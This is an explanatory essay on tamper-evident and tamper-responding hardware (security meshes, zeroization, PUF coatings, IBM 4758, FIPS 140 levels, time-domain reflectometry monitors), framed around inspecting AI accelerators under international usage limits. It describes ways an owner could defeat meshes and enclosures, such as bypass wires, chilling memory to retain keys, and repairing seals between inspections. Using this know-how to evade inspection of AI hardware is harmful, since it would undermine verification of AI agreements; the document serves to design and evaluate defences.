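# Meshes, coatings and physical fingerprints that leave a permanent record of tampering with hardware

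## Why a record of tampering must survive until inspection

Tamper protection is the part of hardware engineering that deals with people who open a device to read or change its contents. Its best-known commercial product is the hardware security module (HSM), a computer that stores secret keys and does cryptography with them inside a protected physical boundary. Banks use HSMs to handle customers' PINs. Many HSMs destroy their secrets when someone breaks in. Other designs rely on a coating or wrapping with a random physical pattern, which an intruder damages when breaking in and cannot easily remake.

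Tamper protection is older than electronics. *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering* (Anderson, 2020), describes naval codebooks with weights in them, so that a crew could throw them overboard before capture, and mechanical cipher machines that lost their key settings when someone opened the case. Couriers also carried paper keys in "tattle-tale containers", which showed whether someone had opened them. A sender who learned that a container had been opened could stop using the key, but this worked only if the sign of opening was still there when someone inspected the container.

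### An owner who may be the adversary

A bank that buys an HSM wants the protection to work, and it can support that protection with locks and guards. *Tamper Resistance – a Cautionary Note* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1996) describes a security module that a service engineer could defeat over two visits. Banks did not much mind, because they kept the modules under observation in a computer room and controlled the visits. Anderson and Kuhn were worried about opponents with completely unsupervised access to many copies of a device at once, as with pay-TV cards and prepayment meters.

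AI accelerators (chips built for AI computation, such as data-center GPUs, together with their attached memory) would fall into this harder class if governments agreed to limit their use. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives the example of a limit that lets the owner run existing models on the chips but forbids large-scale training. Someone would then have to check that owners comply. Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, of which seven include on-site inspectors and four include verification mechanisms on the chip itself.

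O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that most work on chip security has protected the user from outsiders, whereas here the user may be the attacker. The owner keeps the chip in a private building, picks the staff who go near it, and can buy spare units to practice on. If the owner is a state, it may also have good laboratories and hundreds of specialists.

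Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, sketch a possible design for a chip under usage rules. A small trusted processor beside or inside the accelerator checks the accelerator's activity against the rules. An enclosure around both keeps the owner from tampering with the trusted processor. An inspector can visit periodically to examine the enclosure and collect the processor's report. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require continuous on-site verification, with cameras as well as inspectors. Periodic visits are less intrusive, but any tampering between visits has to leave a trace that lasts until the next one.

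A lasting trace deters only an owner who minds being caught. Petrie and Aarne therefore think an enclosure that shows tampering is sufficient for verifying what chips have done, provided that nobody can tamper with a large number of chips unnoticed. To guarantee what chips will do, even after a government openly abandons the agreement, the enclosure must also disable the chip before the intruder gets control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues for the more modest standard of showing tampering, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections, over absolute tamper-proofing. That seems the right place to start because it requires less from the hardware, though it relies heavily on inspectors.

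### Resistance, detection, response and evidence

Engineers tend to treat "tamper-proof" as an aspiration, as Smith (2011), in *Tamper Evidence*, remarks, and they divide the practical techniques into four groups.

- **Tamper resistance** makes entry slow, difficult or expensive. Weingart (2000), in *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems*, compares it to a bank vault, and cites the thick steel case of a cash machine. Resistance alone has an awkward weakness: if the intruder neatly replaces whatever material came out, the owner may never learn of the break-in.
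- **Tamper detection** means that a sensor registers the intrusion while it is happening. The sensor may be a mesh, a dense pattern of conductors around the device, which a circuit monitors for breaks and shorts.
- **Tamper response** is the automatic action that follows detection. The usual one is zeroization, the deliberate erasure of the device's secret keys.
- **Tamper evidence** is a lasting sign of intrusion that someone must look for or measure afterwards. Weingart's examples include brittle packages that crack and white paint that bleeds red when scratched.

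One product can combine tamper resistance, evidence, detection and response. According to Entrust's *Physical Security*, a manual page for a current HSM card, hard epoxy on the card resists tampering and leaves evidence of it, sensors detect abnormal temperature and voltage, and the card erases its unprotected secrets when a sensor trips.

A tamper response happens at once, with nobody present, while tamper evidence has no effect until an auditor inspects the device. Weingart insists that evidence is useless without an audit policy that people follow. A response can also produce evidence, because a device that has erased its key can no longer do things that it could do before, and an inspector can test for that.

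### Keys, attestation and fingerprints

A key is a long random number that a device uses to encrypt data or sign messages. Signatures use a pair of keys. The device holds a private key and signs with it. Anyone may hold the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot make one.

Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity or state. An accelerator might attest to its serial number, the software that controls it and the number of operations it has performed since the inspector's last visit. The inspector looks up the chip's public key in a registry and checks the signature. To make sure the statement isn't a recording of an old one, the inspector can include a new random number in the request and require the chip to sign that too.

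All of this depends on the private key existing only in the chip. Anyone who copies the key out can produce valid signatures for false statements. O'Gara and colleagues therefore prefer that the chip generate its own key pair. If a factory instead creates the key elsewhere, copies it in and then deletes the original, everyone has to trust that the factory really deleted it.

A physically unclonable function (PUF) is an object with random manufacturing variations that people can measure but cannot deliberately reproduce. According to IEEE's *Physical Unclonable Function*, even the original manufacturer cannot reproduce them using the same process. In an old example from Weingart that involves no electronics, a manufacturer heats aluminum above 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit and then quenches it, which produces a web of shallow cracks that is different on every piece. An auditor photographs a case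 made of this aluminum and compares it with the photograph at a later visit.

The crack pattern is the fingerprint, the set of measurements that identifies one particular object. Photographing it is enrolment, the first trusted measurement, which the auditor compares with later ones. If someone opened the case before enrolment, the auditor will record the wrong pattern as the trusted one.

In newer designs, the fingerprint is electrical. *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (Maringer and Hiller, 2025) describes a foil that wraps around a whole circuit board and contains a mesh of electrodes. A circuit inside measures the electrical coupling between the electrodes and turns the measurements into a key each time the device starts. The device needs no battery to guard the key while it is off.

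### Lost information and lost structure

There are two quite different reasons why an intruder might be unable to undo the damage.

Erasing a key destroys information but leaves the memory that held it working as well as before. *Zeroization*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency, requires that no information about a key's value be recoverable after the key is destroyed. The owner could write a new number into the memory but could not restore the old one, because nobody knows it and there are far too many possibilities to try.

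An erased key is a lasting record of tampering only if no copy of the key exists. Commercial HSMs often allow a backup, so that a bank, for example, doesn't lose its keys because a switch failed. Entrust's *Physical security of the HSM* explains that after a tamper event the customer can recover the keys from stored data if enough administrator cardholders agree. A backup like that would defeat the purpose on an AI chip under inspection, because the owner could open the chip, close it, restore the key and pass.

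A damaged crack pattern or a torn foil is lost structure, and protecting this kind of record need not depend on secrecy. Even with a perfect copy of the auditor's photograph, the owner of Weingart's aluminum case would still have to produce a piece of metal with exactly those cracks, which is difficult because manufacturing and repair techniques are limited. I would call this the more empirical of the two claims because it depends on what tools can do. O'Gara and colleagues note that one relevant tool, the focused ion beam (a laboratory instrument that cuts and deposits material on a chip at microscopic scale), is getting cheaper. The claim also depends on the inspector's measurement being fine enough to detect the damage.

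In the scheme described in *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022), the enclosure supplies the key that decrypts the device's other secrets, so damage to the enclosure makes them all inaccessible. The enclosure's measurements need to stay secret because a complete file of them would amount to a copy of the key. An inspector is therefore better off keeping only the chip's public key.

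### One chip over ninety days

Suppose an inspector examines a chip, finds nothing wrong, and returns 90 days later. On day 1 the owner opens the enclosure, alters the part that counts operations, and starts using the chip for forbidden training. On day 80 the owner puts everything back and closes the enclosure. What the inspector finds on day 90 depends on how the designers protected the chip.

An inspector may well find no sign of tampering on an ordinary seal, because the owner has had 79 days to repair it or obtain a convincing replacement. Weingart reported several incidents of counterfeit holographic seals as early as 2000, and Smith says security seals are often easily defeated. Petrie and Aarne accept that people have defeated older seals, but think it would be hard to do this across a large fraction of a data center without someone noticing. With a single chip, detection depends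 on whether the inspector can spot the repair or forgery.

If the device erases its key when the owner breaks in on day 1, the record of tampering exists within minutes. Even if the owner later repairs the device flawlessly, the chip cannot produce a signed statement that matches the registry when the inspector asks for one on day 90. More time would not have helped the owner, because the key no longer exists.

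A missing key shows the inspector that something set off the tamper response between the two visits, but the cause may be innocent. Anderson mentions buying cryptographic modules on eBay that were dead when they arrived, and aircraft holds can get cold enough to trip a temperature alarm. Such an excuse is believable for one dead chip but much less so for several hundred. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator should send a frequent "all OK" signal, which would let the inspector discover the problem on about day 1 instead of day 90.

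The outcome is worse if the owner gets past the sensors before the key is erased. The owner then has the key, and on day 90 the inspector receives a false report with a valid signature.

With a fingerprint, the inspector measures the enclosure and compares the result with the enrolment. The enclosure looks closed, but the hole and its repair have changed the pattern. This works even if the chip had no power on day 1. It is hard to decide how much change to tolerate. Maringer and Hiller include noise, aging, temperature and humidity among the causes of shifted readings in an intact foil, and a tolerance wide enough for all of them may also let a very small hole go undetected. If the chip derives its key from the enclosure, the inspector doesn't need a measuring instrument, because after sufficient damage the chip derives the wrong key on its next start and its attestation fails. But a chip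 that is running on day 1 already has the key in its memory, so it needs live sensing as well.

### Attacks that leave the boundary alone

*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) reports that research in 2025 used physical access to defeat servers' confidential-computing protections, which are meant to hide a customer's data from the company running the machine. These protections do not detect intrusion, so an inspector who relied on them alone could receive a worthless attestation from a machine that showed no sign of trouble.

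Adding a good enclosure would stop that kind of attack, or at least record it, but would do nothing about an attack that never crosses the boundary. Anderson's group spent years on the IBM 4758, a well-known HSM, and never found a way to attack its hardware. They did find flaws in the banking software that most customers ran on it. These flaws let a programmer with ordinary access to the host computer make the module leak PINs or keys without disturbing the mesh.

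AI chips have similar weaknesses. Petrie and Aarne list faults in the chip's low-level software, forbidden work that the checker wrongly classifies as permitted, secret changes to how chips are connected, and backdoors added during design or manufacture. Such a backdoor is already in the chip when the inspector first records the enclosure's fingerprint, so the fingerprint will still match at every later visit.

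Enclosures also can't help with a chip that its owner never declared. Running existing models takes relatively few chips, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* concludes that checks on this use of chips would give high confidence only if they covered virtually all of the relevant clusters.

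## Meshes that erase the key when they are cut

A device that erases its key must do so before an intruder reaches the memory, so its sensors have to detect a cut while it is being made. Early commercial HSMs guarded only the lid. According to *Tamper Resistance*, their makers wired the key memory's power supply through a few switches, so that lifting the lid disconnected the power and erased the keys. This also happened whenever a maintenance crew opened the lid to change the batteries, and the bank's staff then had to reload the keys. An intruder could avoid the switches by cutting through the casing.

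Manufacturers later set the working parts in a solid block of hard epoxy, a step called potting. Epoxy alone only slows an intruder down, because a patient one can scrape it away. In the mid-1980s IBM added a sensor to the epoxy in an experimental system, μABYSS. Its engineers wound thin nichrome wire loosely around the electronics and connected it to a circuit that would erase the keys if the wire broke. But metal and epoxy are so different that slow abrasion removes the epoxy and leaves the wires standing, and an intruder who can see a wire can attach a bypass before cutting it. In 2018 the researcher Sergei Skorobogatov used careful etching to expose a battery-powered chip in an authentication token, which suggests that a decent laboratory could also attack a live circuit protected by wires in epoxy.

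IBM's later products therefore used conductors that resemble the material around them. The 4753, from 1991, had a membrane with a pattern of conductive ink inside a tougher, chemically similar material. The 4758 developed the same idea further, and its designers published an unusually full account of it.

### The layers of the IBM 4758

IBM's 4758, which went on sale in August 1997, is a plug-in server card containing a complete small computer, with a 66 MHz processor, memory, circuits that speed up cryptography and a hardware random number generator. Smith and Weingart (1998) describe its packaging in *Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*. They did not think any affordable package could keep out a dedicated attacker by toughness alone, or reliably show afterwards that one had been inside. Their design uses a tough package to make entry slow and messy enough for the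 sensors to detect.

The basic element is a grid of conductors, and a monitoring circuit detects breaks, shorts and changes in how well the grid conducts. The conductors are non-metallic, and *Tamper Resistance* describes them as four overlapping zigzag patterns in a sheet of urethane, a kind of plastic. The card has several layers of grid. The circuit also responds when one layer touches another, so a tool can trigger it by pushing material from an upper grid into a lower one, even if neither grid breaks.

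The grids are flexible, and IBM folds them around the electronics like wrapping paper around a box. A rigid case would have seams and corners where an attacker could try to get in. The card needs an outside connection for power and data, but an ordinary connector would leave a hole in the wrapping, so IBM runs a thin, flat, flexible cable out between the folds. Anyone who tries to follow the cable inward has to work along a narrow path with sensing material on both sides.

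Once the package is wrapped, the factory embeds it in potting that closely resembles the conductors physically and chemically. An intruder has trouble finding a conductor, let alone attaching anything to it. A solvent or abrasive that removes the potting also tends to remove the conductors, which was not true of nichrome wire in epoxy.

A grounded metal shield reduces the radio signals that leak out of the card, which can reveal something about the computation inside. It also keeps outside interference from disturbing the card. Published accounts differ on where the shield is. Smith and Weingart describe it as surrounding the finished block, while *Tamper Resistance* says solid aluminum shielding goes inside the mesh, because an intruder could cut a slot in an outer shield and the slot would act as an antenna. A photograph of a partly opened card in the same chapter shows the aluminum between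 the circuitry and the mesh. Both accounts would be right if the card had metal on both sides of the mesh, but the inner shield is the one that matters for leakage, because nobody can reach it without first getting through the sensors.

None of these layers has to be perfect. Smith and Weingart reason that an intruder must repeat work with a low chance of success at each layer, while passing through outer layers that may still be active. If an intruder had a one-in-five chance of crossing each of three grids undetected, and the attempts were independent, the chance of crossing all three would be one in 125. Real attempts are not independent, because an intruder who learns how to cross one grid also learns something about the next.

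### Destroying the key in hardware

The card keeps its most important secrets in static RAM, a type of memory that stores each bit in a small loop of transistors for as long as it has power. When the server is off, a battery powers both the memory and the sensors, so the mesh stays active in a warehouse or in the post.

Overwriting a key with zeros takes a working processor and enough energy to finish, and an intruder may have damaged the processor or cut the supply. Smith, Perez and colleagues (1999), in *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*, say that it is very difficult to guarantee this energy in every possible scenario. Their circuit instead switches the memory's power connection to ground. This removes the supply and drains the remaining charge, so the memory loses its contents.

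A memory chip can also draw a little power through its data, address and control lines. If these lines still carried a voltage during erasure, current could flow into the chip and preserve some of the bits. At the moment of erasure, the circuit therefore puts all of them into a high-impedance state, in which almost no current can flow, and holds the rest of the card in reset. It does this without software. Dyer, Lindemann and colleagues (2001), in *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor*, call a software response unreliable and too slow.

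Battery-backed memory is scarce, so the card stores programs and customers' data in flash memory, which holds its contents without power. No circuit can guarantee enough energy to erase flash during an attack, so Dyer and colleagues assume that an intruder willing to destroy the card can read whatever is there. Sensitive data in flash is therefore encrypted with a key kept in battery-backed memory, so that erasing a few dozen bytes makes megabytes of data unreadable.

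Dyer and colleagues note that a damaged card might still run the same application after its key is erased, though it could no longer authenticate itself or read its encrypted storage. An AI chip with this kind of tamper response might also keep computing after an intrusion.

The record's lasting value depends on how the key was created. As the last step of manufacture, each 4758 generates a key pair inside the finished package, using its own source of randomness. It exports only the public key, which IBM then certifies. IBM keeps no copy of the private key, and its support team chose not to revive cards that had erased themselves.

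### Cold, radiation and old values

Shorting the power line destroys the key only if the static RAM loses its data quickly. Several conditions can preserve the data, and an intruder can create some of them.

Cooling the memory is the best-known way to stop the key from being erased. According to *Tamper Resistance*, static RAM below about −20 °C can keep its contents for several seconds after the power goes, and at the temperature of liquid nitrogen it can keep them for minutes. Smith and Weingart warn that a cold enough memory retains data even with its power connection shorted to ground. An intruder who chilled the card first could then set off every sensor without losing the key. The card has to act before it gets that cold, so a temperature sensor triggers erasure at a preset lower limit. A card can therefore erase its key and become unusable in an aircraft hold, where temperatures can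 fall to −40 °C. The designers knew this, but arming the cards after delivery would have left time for somebody to alter a card before it held any secrets to erase.

Ionizing radiation can also fix data in static RAM and may disrupt the protective circuits. The 4758 has a radiation sensor that triggers erasure when it detects a significant dose.

A memory cell that holds the same value for years changes physically, and afterwards tends to return to that value when switched on. In one security module that had used the same master keys for some years, about 90 percent of the relevant bits returned to their old values. This is nearly as bad as revealing all of them, because an attacker can find the rest by search. DES, the cipher that banks mostly used at the time, has a 56-bit key. If 50 of the bits are right but the attacker doesn't know which, there are about 32 million ways to choose the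 six wrong ones, compared with 72 quadrillion possible keys for an attacker who has none of the bits. The 4758's software counters this by periodically inverting the stored data, so that each cell spends about as long holding a one as holding a zero.

These effects vary between chips, and memory makers have little reason to control the variation. *Tamper Resistance* reports that a product might pass a test with one batch of static RAM and fail it with the same make of chip a year later. A company that relied on this kind of erasure would need to keep testing the chips it bought for as long as it built the product.

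The 4758 also guards against conditions that could make its processor malfunction. The card holds the processor in reset if the supply voltage is too low, and treats too high a voltage as tampering. It stops working above its operating temperature limit and erases its keys above its storage temperature limit. It generates its clock signals internally because an outsider who controlled the clock could cause errors by adding or removing pulses.

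### What a Level 4 certificate means

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, and independent laboratories test products against it. The original version, FIPS 140-1, had four levels. Level 1 required no physical security, Level 2 required a basic amount, and Level 3 was meant to require substantial protection. According to Smith, Perez and colleagues, Level 4 required the package to resist any attack the laboratory tried, and the maker had to provide a formal mathematical proof about the software. The 4758 was the first product to pass at Level 4.

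The hardest part of the physical test was agreeing on what counted as a hole. Taken literally, Level 4 allowed no undetected penetration, but no sensor can detect holes of every size. IBM, the laboratory and NIST therefore negotiated a specification based on the best drilling technology of the day. The certificate therefore means that the mesh would detect the smallest hole that experts in the late 1990s thought anyone could usefully make, and tools have improved since then.

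IBM's documentation for the test came to nearly 1,000 pages. Smith, Perez and colleagues report that working out how to make the package on a production line was at least as complicated as designing it. Any proposal to copy the design should take this into account, since a laboratory prototype would leave the production work undone.

A product's overall level is the lowest of its ratings in the separate areas of the standard. Cryptsoft's *Certificate 117* (2000) lists the 4758-023 variant at Level 4 for module design and interfaces but at Level 3 for physical security, so its overall level was 3. A buyer who knew only that "the 4758" had passed at Level 4 could have bought this variant by mistake.

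The gap between Levels 3 and 4 is large. IBM engineers originally proposed six levels, and the standard adopted the first three and the sixth, which became Level 4. *Tamper Resistance* says that experts could often attack Level 3 devices easily, and that many of the better commercial products aimed for a level of protection between the two.

FIPS 140-3, which came into force in September 2019, mostly refers to international standards, and its requirements are in ISO 19790. At Level 4, ISO 19790 requires an envelope that detects penetration from any direction and immediately erases unprotected secrets, whether or not the module has outside power. The module must also have built-in protection against abnormal voltage and temperature. Under FIPS 140-1, a maker could choose exhaustive testing instead, though IBM thought that impractical for anything with more than one complex component. ISO 19790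 also adds protection against faults induced by an attacker.

IBM has continued the line. NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023) covers the IBM 4770, and *Certificate #4553* covers the 4769. Both give an overall Level 4 under FIPS 140-2, the version before the current one. The older 4767 also reached Level 4, but NIST has already moved *Certificate #3164*, which covers it, to its historical list. Under NIST's timetable, all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates move to that list after September 21, 2026, and agencies can use these modules for new systems only up to that date. The move does not make the 4770's mesh any weaker, but the certificate no longer helps IBM sell the module to the US government.

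IBM's competitors have mostly sought the lower certification, Level 3. Utimaco announced its result in *u.trust GP HSM Se-Series Achieves FIPS 140-3 Level 3 Certification*, and Intelligence Community News reported the same result for the Luna T-Series in *Thales TCT's post quantum HSM achieves FIPS 140 3 Level 3*.

| Product | Version of the standard | Overall level | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
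| IBM 4758 | FIPS 140-1 | 4 | Superseded; first product at this level |
| IBM 4758-023 | FIPS 140-1 | 3 | Superseded |
| IBM 4767 | FIPS 140-2 | 4 | Historical list |
| IBM 4769 and 4770 | FIPS 140-2 | 4 | Past the cutoff for new systems |
| Utimaco u.trust Se-Series | FIPS 140-3 | 3 | Validated under the current version |
| Thales Luna T-Series | FIPS 140-3 | 3 | Validated under the current version |

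Most buyers keep their HSMs in guarded rooms and may reasonably think Level 3 is enough. Level 4 is the relevant comparison for an AI chip in its owner's building, and few companies have experience making hardware that meets it.

### Measuring resistance and capacitance

The protection a mesh gives depends on the circuit that monitors it. The simplest method is to send a small current through a conductor and measure its resistance. A cut raises the resistance sharply, and a short to a neighboring conductor usually lowers it. Thales' *Mesh Sensor*, a circuit design that chipmakers can build into their own products, does this at up to 16 points, each with separate alarms for readings that are too low and too high. It detects a change in less than 100 microseconds, which is very fast compared with drilling.

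The thresholds have to allow for harmless changes. Thales rates its sensor from −40 to 125 °C. Copper's resistance rises by about 0.4 percent per degree, so a copper mesh at the top of that range would have over 80 percent more resistance than at the bottom. A designer can correct for much of this with a thermometer, or by comparing adjacent conductors that warm up together. Some error always remains, so the threshold has to be wider than that error.

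A clean break is easy to detect, but partial damage is much harder. If a conductor is half a millimeter wide and five meters long, a hole that removes somewhat more than half its width at one spot adds about as much resistance as another half millimeter of length, or 0.01 percent of the total. Warming the whole mesh by a fortieth of a degree has the same effect. The designer can use narrower conductors, which a hole of the same size would sever, or divide the mesh into many short sections and measure each one separately.

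An intruder can also defeat a resistance measurement by attaching a bypass with the right resistance and then cutting the section it replaces, which barely changes the reading. The 4758 guards against this with conductors that are hard to find and hard to connect to. Some other monitors send pulses through the mesh at unpredictable times and check that the same pulses come out at the far end, so an intruder cannot simply feed in a steady false signal.

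Capacitance measures how much charge two conductors store per volt between them. It depends on their area, their distance apart and the material in the gap. Drilling away part of a conductor reduces its area and therefore the capacitance. A metal tool can change the reading just by coming close, so this method can detect an intruder who has not yet touched anything. However, damp air or a hand on the outside of the case can also change the reading. Capacitance also changes little when the damage is small compared with the whole conductor.

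Hackaday's *Tamper Detection With Time-Domain Reflectometry* (2026) says that neither method easily combines high sensitivity with few errors. Errors are unusually serious in these devices because a false alarm permanently destroys the key.

### Timing echoes in the mesh

Time-domain reflectometry is an old technique for finding faults in cables. A circuit sends a sharp electrical pulse down the conductor, and part of the pulse reflects wherever the conductor's electrical properties change. The circuit records these reflections, so a single measurement produces a series of echoes rather than one number for the entire length.

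The size of an echo depends on impedance, which is the ratio of voltage to current in the traveling pulse. If the conductor has impedance Z₀ and the pulse meets a point with impedance Z, the reflected fraction is

(Z − Z₀) / (Z + Z₀).

The whole pulse comes back from a complete break, where Z is effectively infinite, and from a short to ground, where Z is zero, though the short inverts it. An undamaged conductor still produces many small echoes because of its bends and slight variations in its width and distance from other layers, and the pattern of these echoes is the mesh's fingerprint.

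*High Fidelity Security Mesh Monitoring using Low-Cost, Embedded Time Domain Reflectometry* (Götte and Scheuermann, 2025) describes a monitor of this kind built from less than 10 euros' worth of ordinary components. It distinguishes events 200 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) apart or closer, and its pulse rises in less than 200 picoseconds. Götte and Scheuermann report a 25-fold improvement over earlier work.

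Signals on a circuit board travel about 15 centimeters in a nanosecond, and an echo covers the distance twice. Two echoes 200 picoseconds apart therefore come from points about 1.5 centimeters apart on the conductor. With 25 times less resolution, echoes from points up to nearly 40 centimeters apart would blur together.

A faster pulse also makes small disturbances easier to detect. An intruder who touches the mesh with a probe without cutting it might not change its resistance at all, but the probe adds a tiny capacitance C. For a pulse with rise time t, the resulting echo is roughly Z₀C/2t of the pulse's height. With a 50-ohm conductor and a probe of one picofarad, a 200-picosecond pulse gives an echo of about 12 percent. A pulse that took 25 times as long to rise would give an echo of 0.5 percent, which could easily disappear in the noise.

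Hackaday describes the circuit, in which a common microcontroller generates the pulses and takes the readings, using a timer with very fine steps and two fast converters that turn voltages into numbers. The converters can't take a new reading every 200 picoseconds, but the mesh gives the same echoes each time, so the circuit sends repeated pulses and takes each reading slightly later after the pulse until it has the complete shape of the echoes. An amplifier chip that normally cleans up the signal in an HDMI video cable gives the pulses their sharp edge. Software then compares the echoes with the stored fingerprint, and the device erases its data if enough successive measurements show a significant change.

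Götte and Scheuermann's mesh can be an ordinary printed circuit board that any circuit-board factory can make, which is a large part of its appeal. The 4758's wrapping needs special materials and a special process, and few outsiders can make one to study.

*High Fidelity Security Mesh Monitoring* describes tests on small boards with four meshes each, two on each side. The design files mention about 120 labeled specimens. Each recording contained 12 sets of readings, along with calibration runs in which the circuit disconnected the mesh, so that the researchers could separate the mesh's echoes from those of the measuring board. They then tried several advanced attacks, including touching a trace with an oscilloscope probe and soldering tiny connections onto it, and a simple classifier detected all of them.

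The monitor could also detect differences between copies of the same mesh. If someone ruined a mesh and fitted a new copy, the fingerprint would therefore be wrong, even if every trace was intact and every resistance correct. A resistance threshold would not detect this replacement.

The monitor could still miss some attacks despite its perfect score. Even if each of the 120 specimens had undergone a separate attack, a monitor that missed 2.5 percent of attacks would have about a one-in-twenty chance of catching all 120. The attacks also came from the monitor's designers, and an opponent would look for one they hadn't tried. Hackaday suggests that getting past the monitor would take great skill and custom equipment, such as a non-conductive drill bit, which would disturb the signals less.

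Temperature is another difficulty because it also affects the monitor's readings. A product would have to tell a warm mesh from a damaged one over years of use, on a device that gets much hotter than a laboratory bench. One reader of Hackaday's article proposed a grounded shield over the mesh to stop nearby fingers from causing false alarms. The shield might also add protection, since cutting it would change the impedance of the mesh underneath.

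The prototype needs more work before it could become a product. The amplifier on the published circuit board doesn't work, and the researchers soldered four different replacements in place by hand. Their setup saved a series of measurements about every 30 seconds, though copying out the data may have taken some of that time. A device that waited half a minute, and then waited again for confirmation, would give an intruder far too long. Götte and Scheuermann's publication page lists a "functional" badge from the journal's reviewers for the data and code. The badge means that the material runs, not that another laboratory has repeated the attacks.

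### Meshes in products on sale

Manufacturers publish little about their meshes, so Götte took some apart. Götte's 2026 talk *Tamper-Sensing Meshes in the Wild*, given under the name jaseg, covered about 30 devices. Most had meshes made with ordinary processes for rigid or flexible circuit boards, with features of half a millimeter or larger.

Features of half a millimeter are coarse, because a tool thinner than the gap between two conductors may pass through a single layer without touching either. If it hits a conductor, it may leave part of the width intact. A second layer with its conductors under the gaps in the first blocks the straight path. Security therefore does not depend on feature size alone, but a designer who uses large features has to compensate with more layers or a more sensitive monitor.

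According to jaseg, the simple screen printing that factories use for keyboard membranes can produce a mesh at least as secure as those in most of the surveyed devices, so the survey does not show that better meshes are hard to make. Most manufacturers evidently do only what their customers and certifiers require. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to protect AI chips, because it suggests that meshes could be improved cheaply. It also means that the number of products with meshes is weak evidence of how well meshes withstand a state laboratory.

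The survey also supports Götte and Scheuermann's choice of test material. Because so many commercial meshes are made with standard circuit-board processes, results from a standard circuit board should apply to them reasonably well. The results apply less well to the 4758, whose non-metallic conductors would probably weaken a fast pulse much sooner than copper does.

Payment terminals show what can happen when sensors cover only part of a device. They sit on shop counters, where criminals can reach them and sometimes swap them. *Tamper Resistance* mentions models that attackers could compromise trivially, which led to counterfeit cards. More recently, the researcher Stefan Gloor took apart a Worldline Yomani XR. According to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, the terminal had pressure-sensitive connectors and copper traces to detect opening, but a debugging port behind a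 small hatch on the outside gave full control of its Linux system without a password.

The sensors did not trigger because nobody had crossed them. The damage was limited, though, because Linux handled only networking and updates, while a separate secure processor handled the cards and PINs. The designers seem to have protected the part they thought mattered and left the rest mostly open.

That division makes sense in a payment terminal, but it could be a serious weakness in an AI chip under inspection. If the signing key is behind a mesh but the software that counts the chip's operations runs outside it, the owner could change the software and make the protected part sign a false count without touching the mesh.

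### Living with a battery

All of these monitors need constant power throughout the device's life, because an intruder will attack when the power is off. *FORTRESS* (2021), a paper on battery-free enclosures, names constant monitoring and the limited battery life it causes as the most severe drawbacks of earlier designs.

The battery limits what the monitor can do. A lithium battery with a capacity of 1,000 milliamp-hours can supply an average of about 23 microamps for five years, and the memory and the temperature, voltage and radiation sensors use some of that. An echo-timing circuit that drew 20 milliamps while measuring could run for only about one millisecond in every second, even if nothing else used the battery. A resistance sensor uses much less power and can stay on continuously. A designer might reasonably use resistance to catch crude cuts at once and echo timing, which is more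 sensitive, at intervals, but the intervals would need to be shorter than the time an attacker takes to get from the mesh to the key.

A battery inside the mesh can't be replaced without destroying the key, so the device has a fixed lifespan. Since about 2000, better HSMs have kept their batteries outside the protected core, where a technician can change them. Smith and Weingart list mistakes in removing the battery among the ordinary reasons that a 4758 erases itself. The device has to treat a disconnected battery as an attack, because disconnecting it is also one of the first things an intruder would try.

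A bank can reload erased keys from a backup, but a chip under inspection would have no backup. An inspector who found its key missing could not tell whether the battery had run out or someone had drilled through the mesh.

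## Chip coatings that supply the key

A PUF can avoid the battery that a mesh depends on, because the chip measures a physical object whenever it needs the key and deletes the key after use. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that designers of AI chips explore PUFs for this reason.

For a single chip, an obvious thing to measure is the coating on top. Chip coatings are one of the earliest examples of this principle, which researchers later used to wrap whole circuit boards. The coating's designers published enough numbers for others to check how much protection it gave.

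### Posch's active coating

In *Protecting Devices by Active Coating* (1998), Posch wanted to protect smart cards, whose technical standards leave no room for a battery. An intruder could etch away an ordinary coating and put probes on the working chip. Posch proposed an uneven mixture of conducting and insulating material, so that no two coatings would have the same electrical properties. Tiny metal pads on the chip's surface touch the coating. The chip applies a signal at some pads, measures the voltage at others and combines the readings using a hash function, a calculation whose output changes completely if any input changes. The output is the key that decrypts the card's other secrets and can also decrypt parts of the program.

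The demonstration was much simpler than the proposal. Posch used a block of resin as the chip, the tips of eight thin wires as the pads, and graphite and paint as the coating. Touching this coating with a metal probe changed the resistance between two pads by over 10 percent. Posch also coated a sample chip with resin, silver and graphite to study its resistance and capacitance. Posch estimated that a real chip would need 30 to 80 pads supplying two to four bits each, for a total of 60 to 320 bits.

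Getting the same bits from the coating every time is difficult, and a single wrong bit produces an unrelated key. Posch suggested discarding readings close to a rounding boundary, storing corrections for different temperatures, and using feedback to track the coating as it aged. The feedback works only if the device is never out of use for long. A spare AI chip might spend a year in a warehouse, where its coating would drift untracked.

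Posch argued that this design could not raise a false alarm, because a bad reading does not erase anything. The chip derives the wrong key, fails to decrypt its secrets and can try again later. This is true for a temporary disturbance, but a coating that changed permanently with age would lock the owner out just as a drilled one would.

### Particles over a comb

In *Read-Proof Hardware from Protective Coatings* (2006), Tuyls, Schrijen and colleagues at Philips Research built chips that measured their own coatings. They wanted to keep keys out of permanent memory because memory has to hold a one and a zero in physically different states, and anyone who can reach it with good enough instruments can tell them apart.

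The Philips coating consists of aluminophosphate, a hard and fairly inert material, mixed with particles of titanium nitride and titanium dioxide. Titanium nitride is very hard, conducts electricity and absorbs light from infrared to ultraviolet, which makes the coating opaque. Titanium dioxide also absorbs ultraviolet. The manufacturer sprays the mixture onto the finished chip, and the particles settle in random places.

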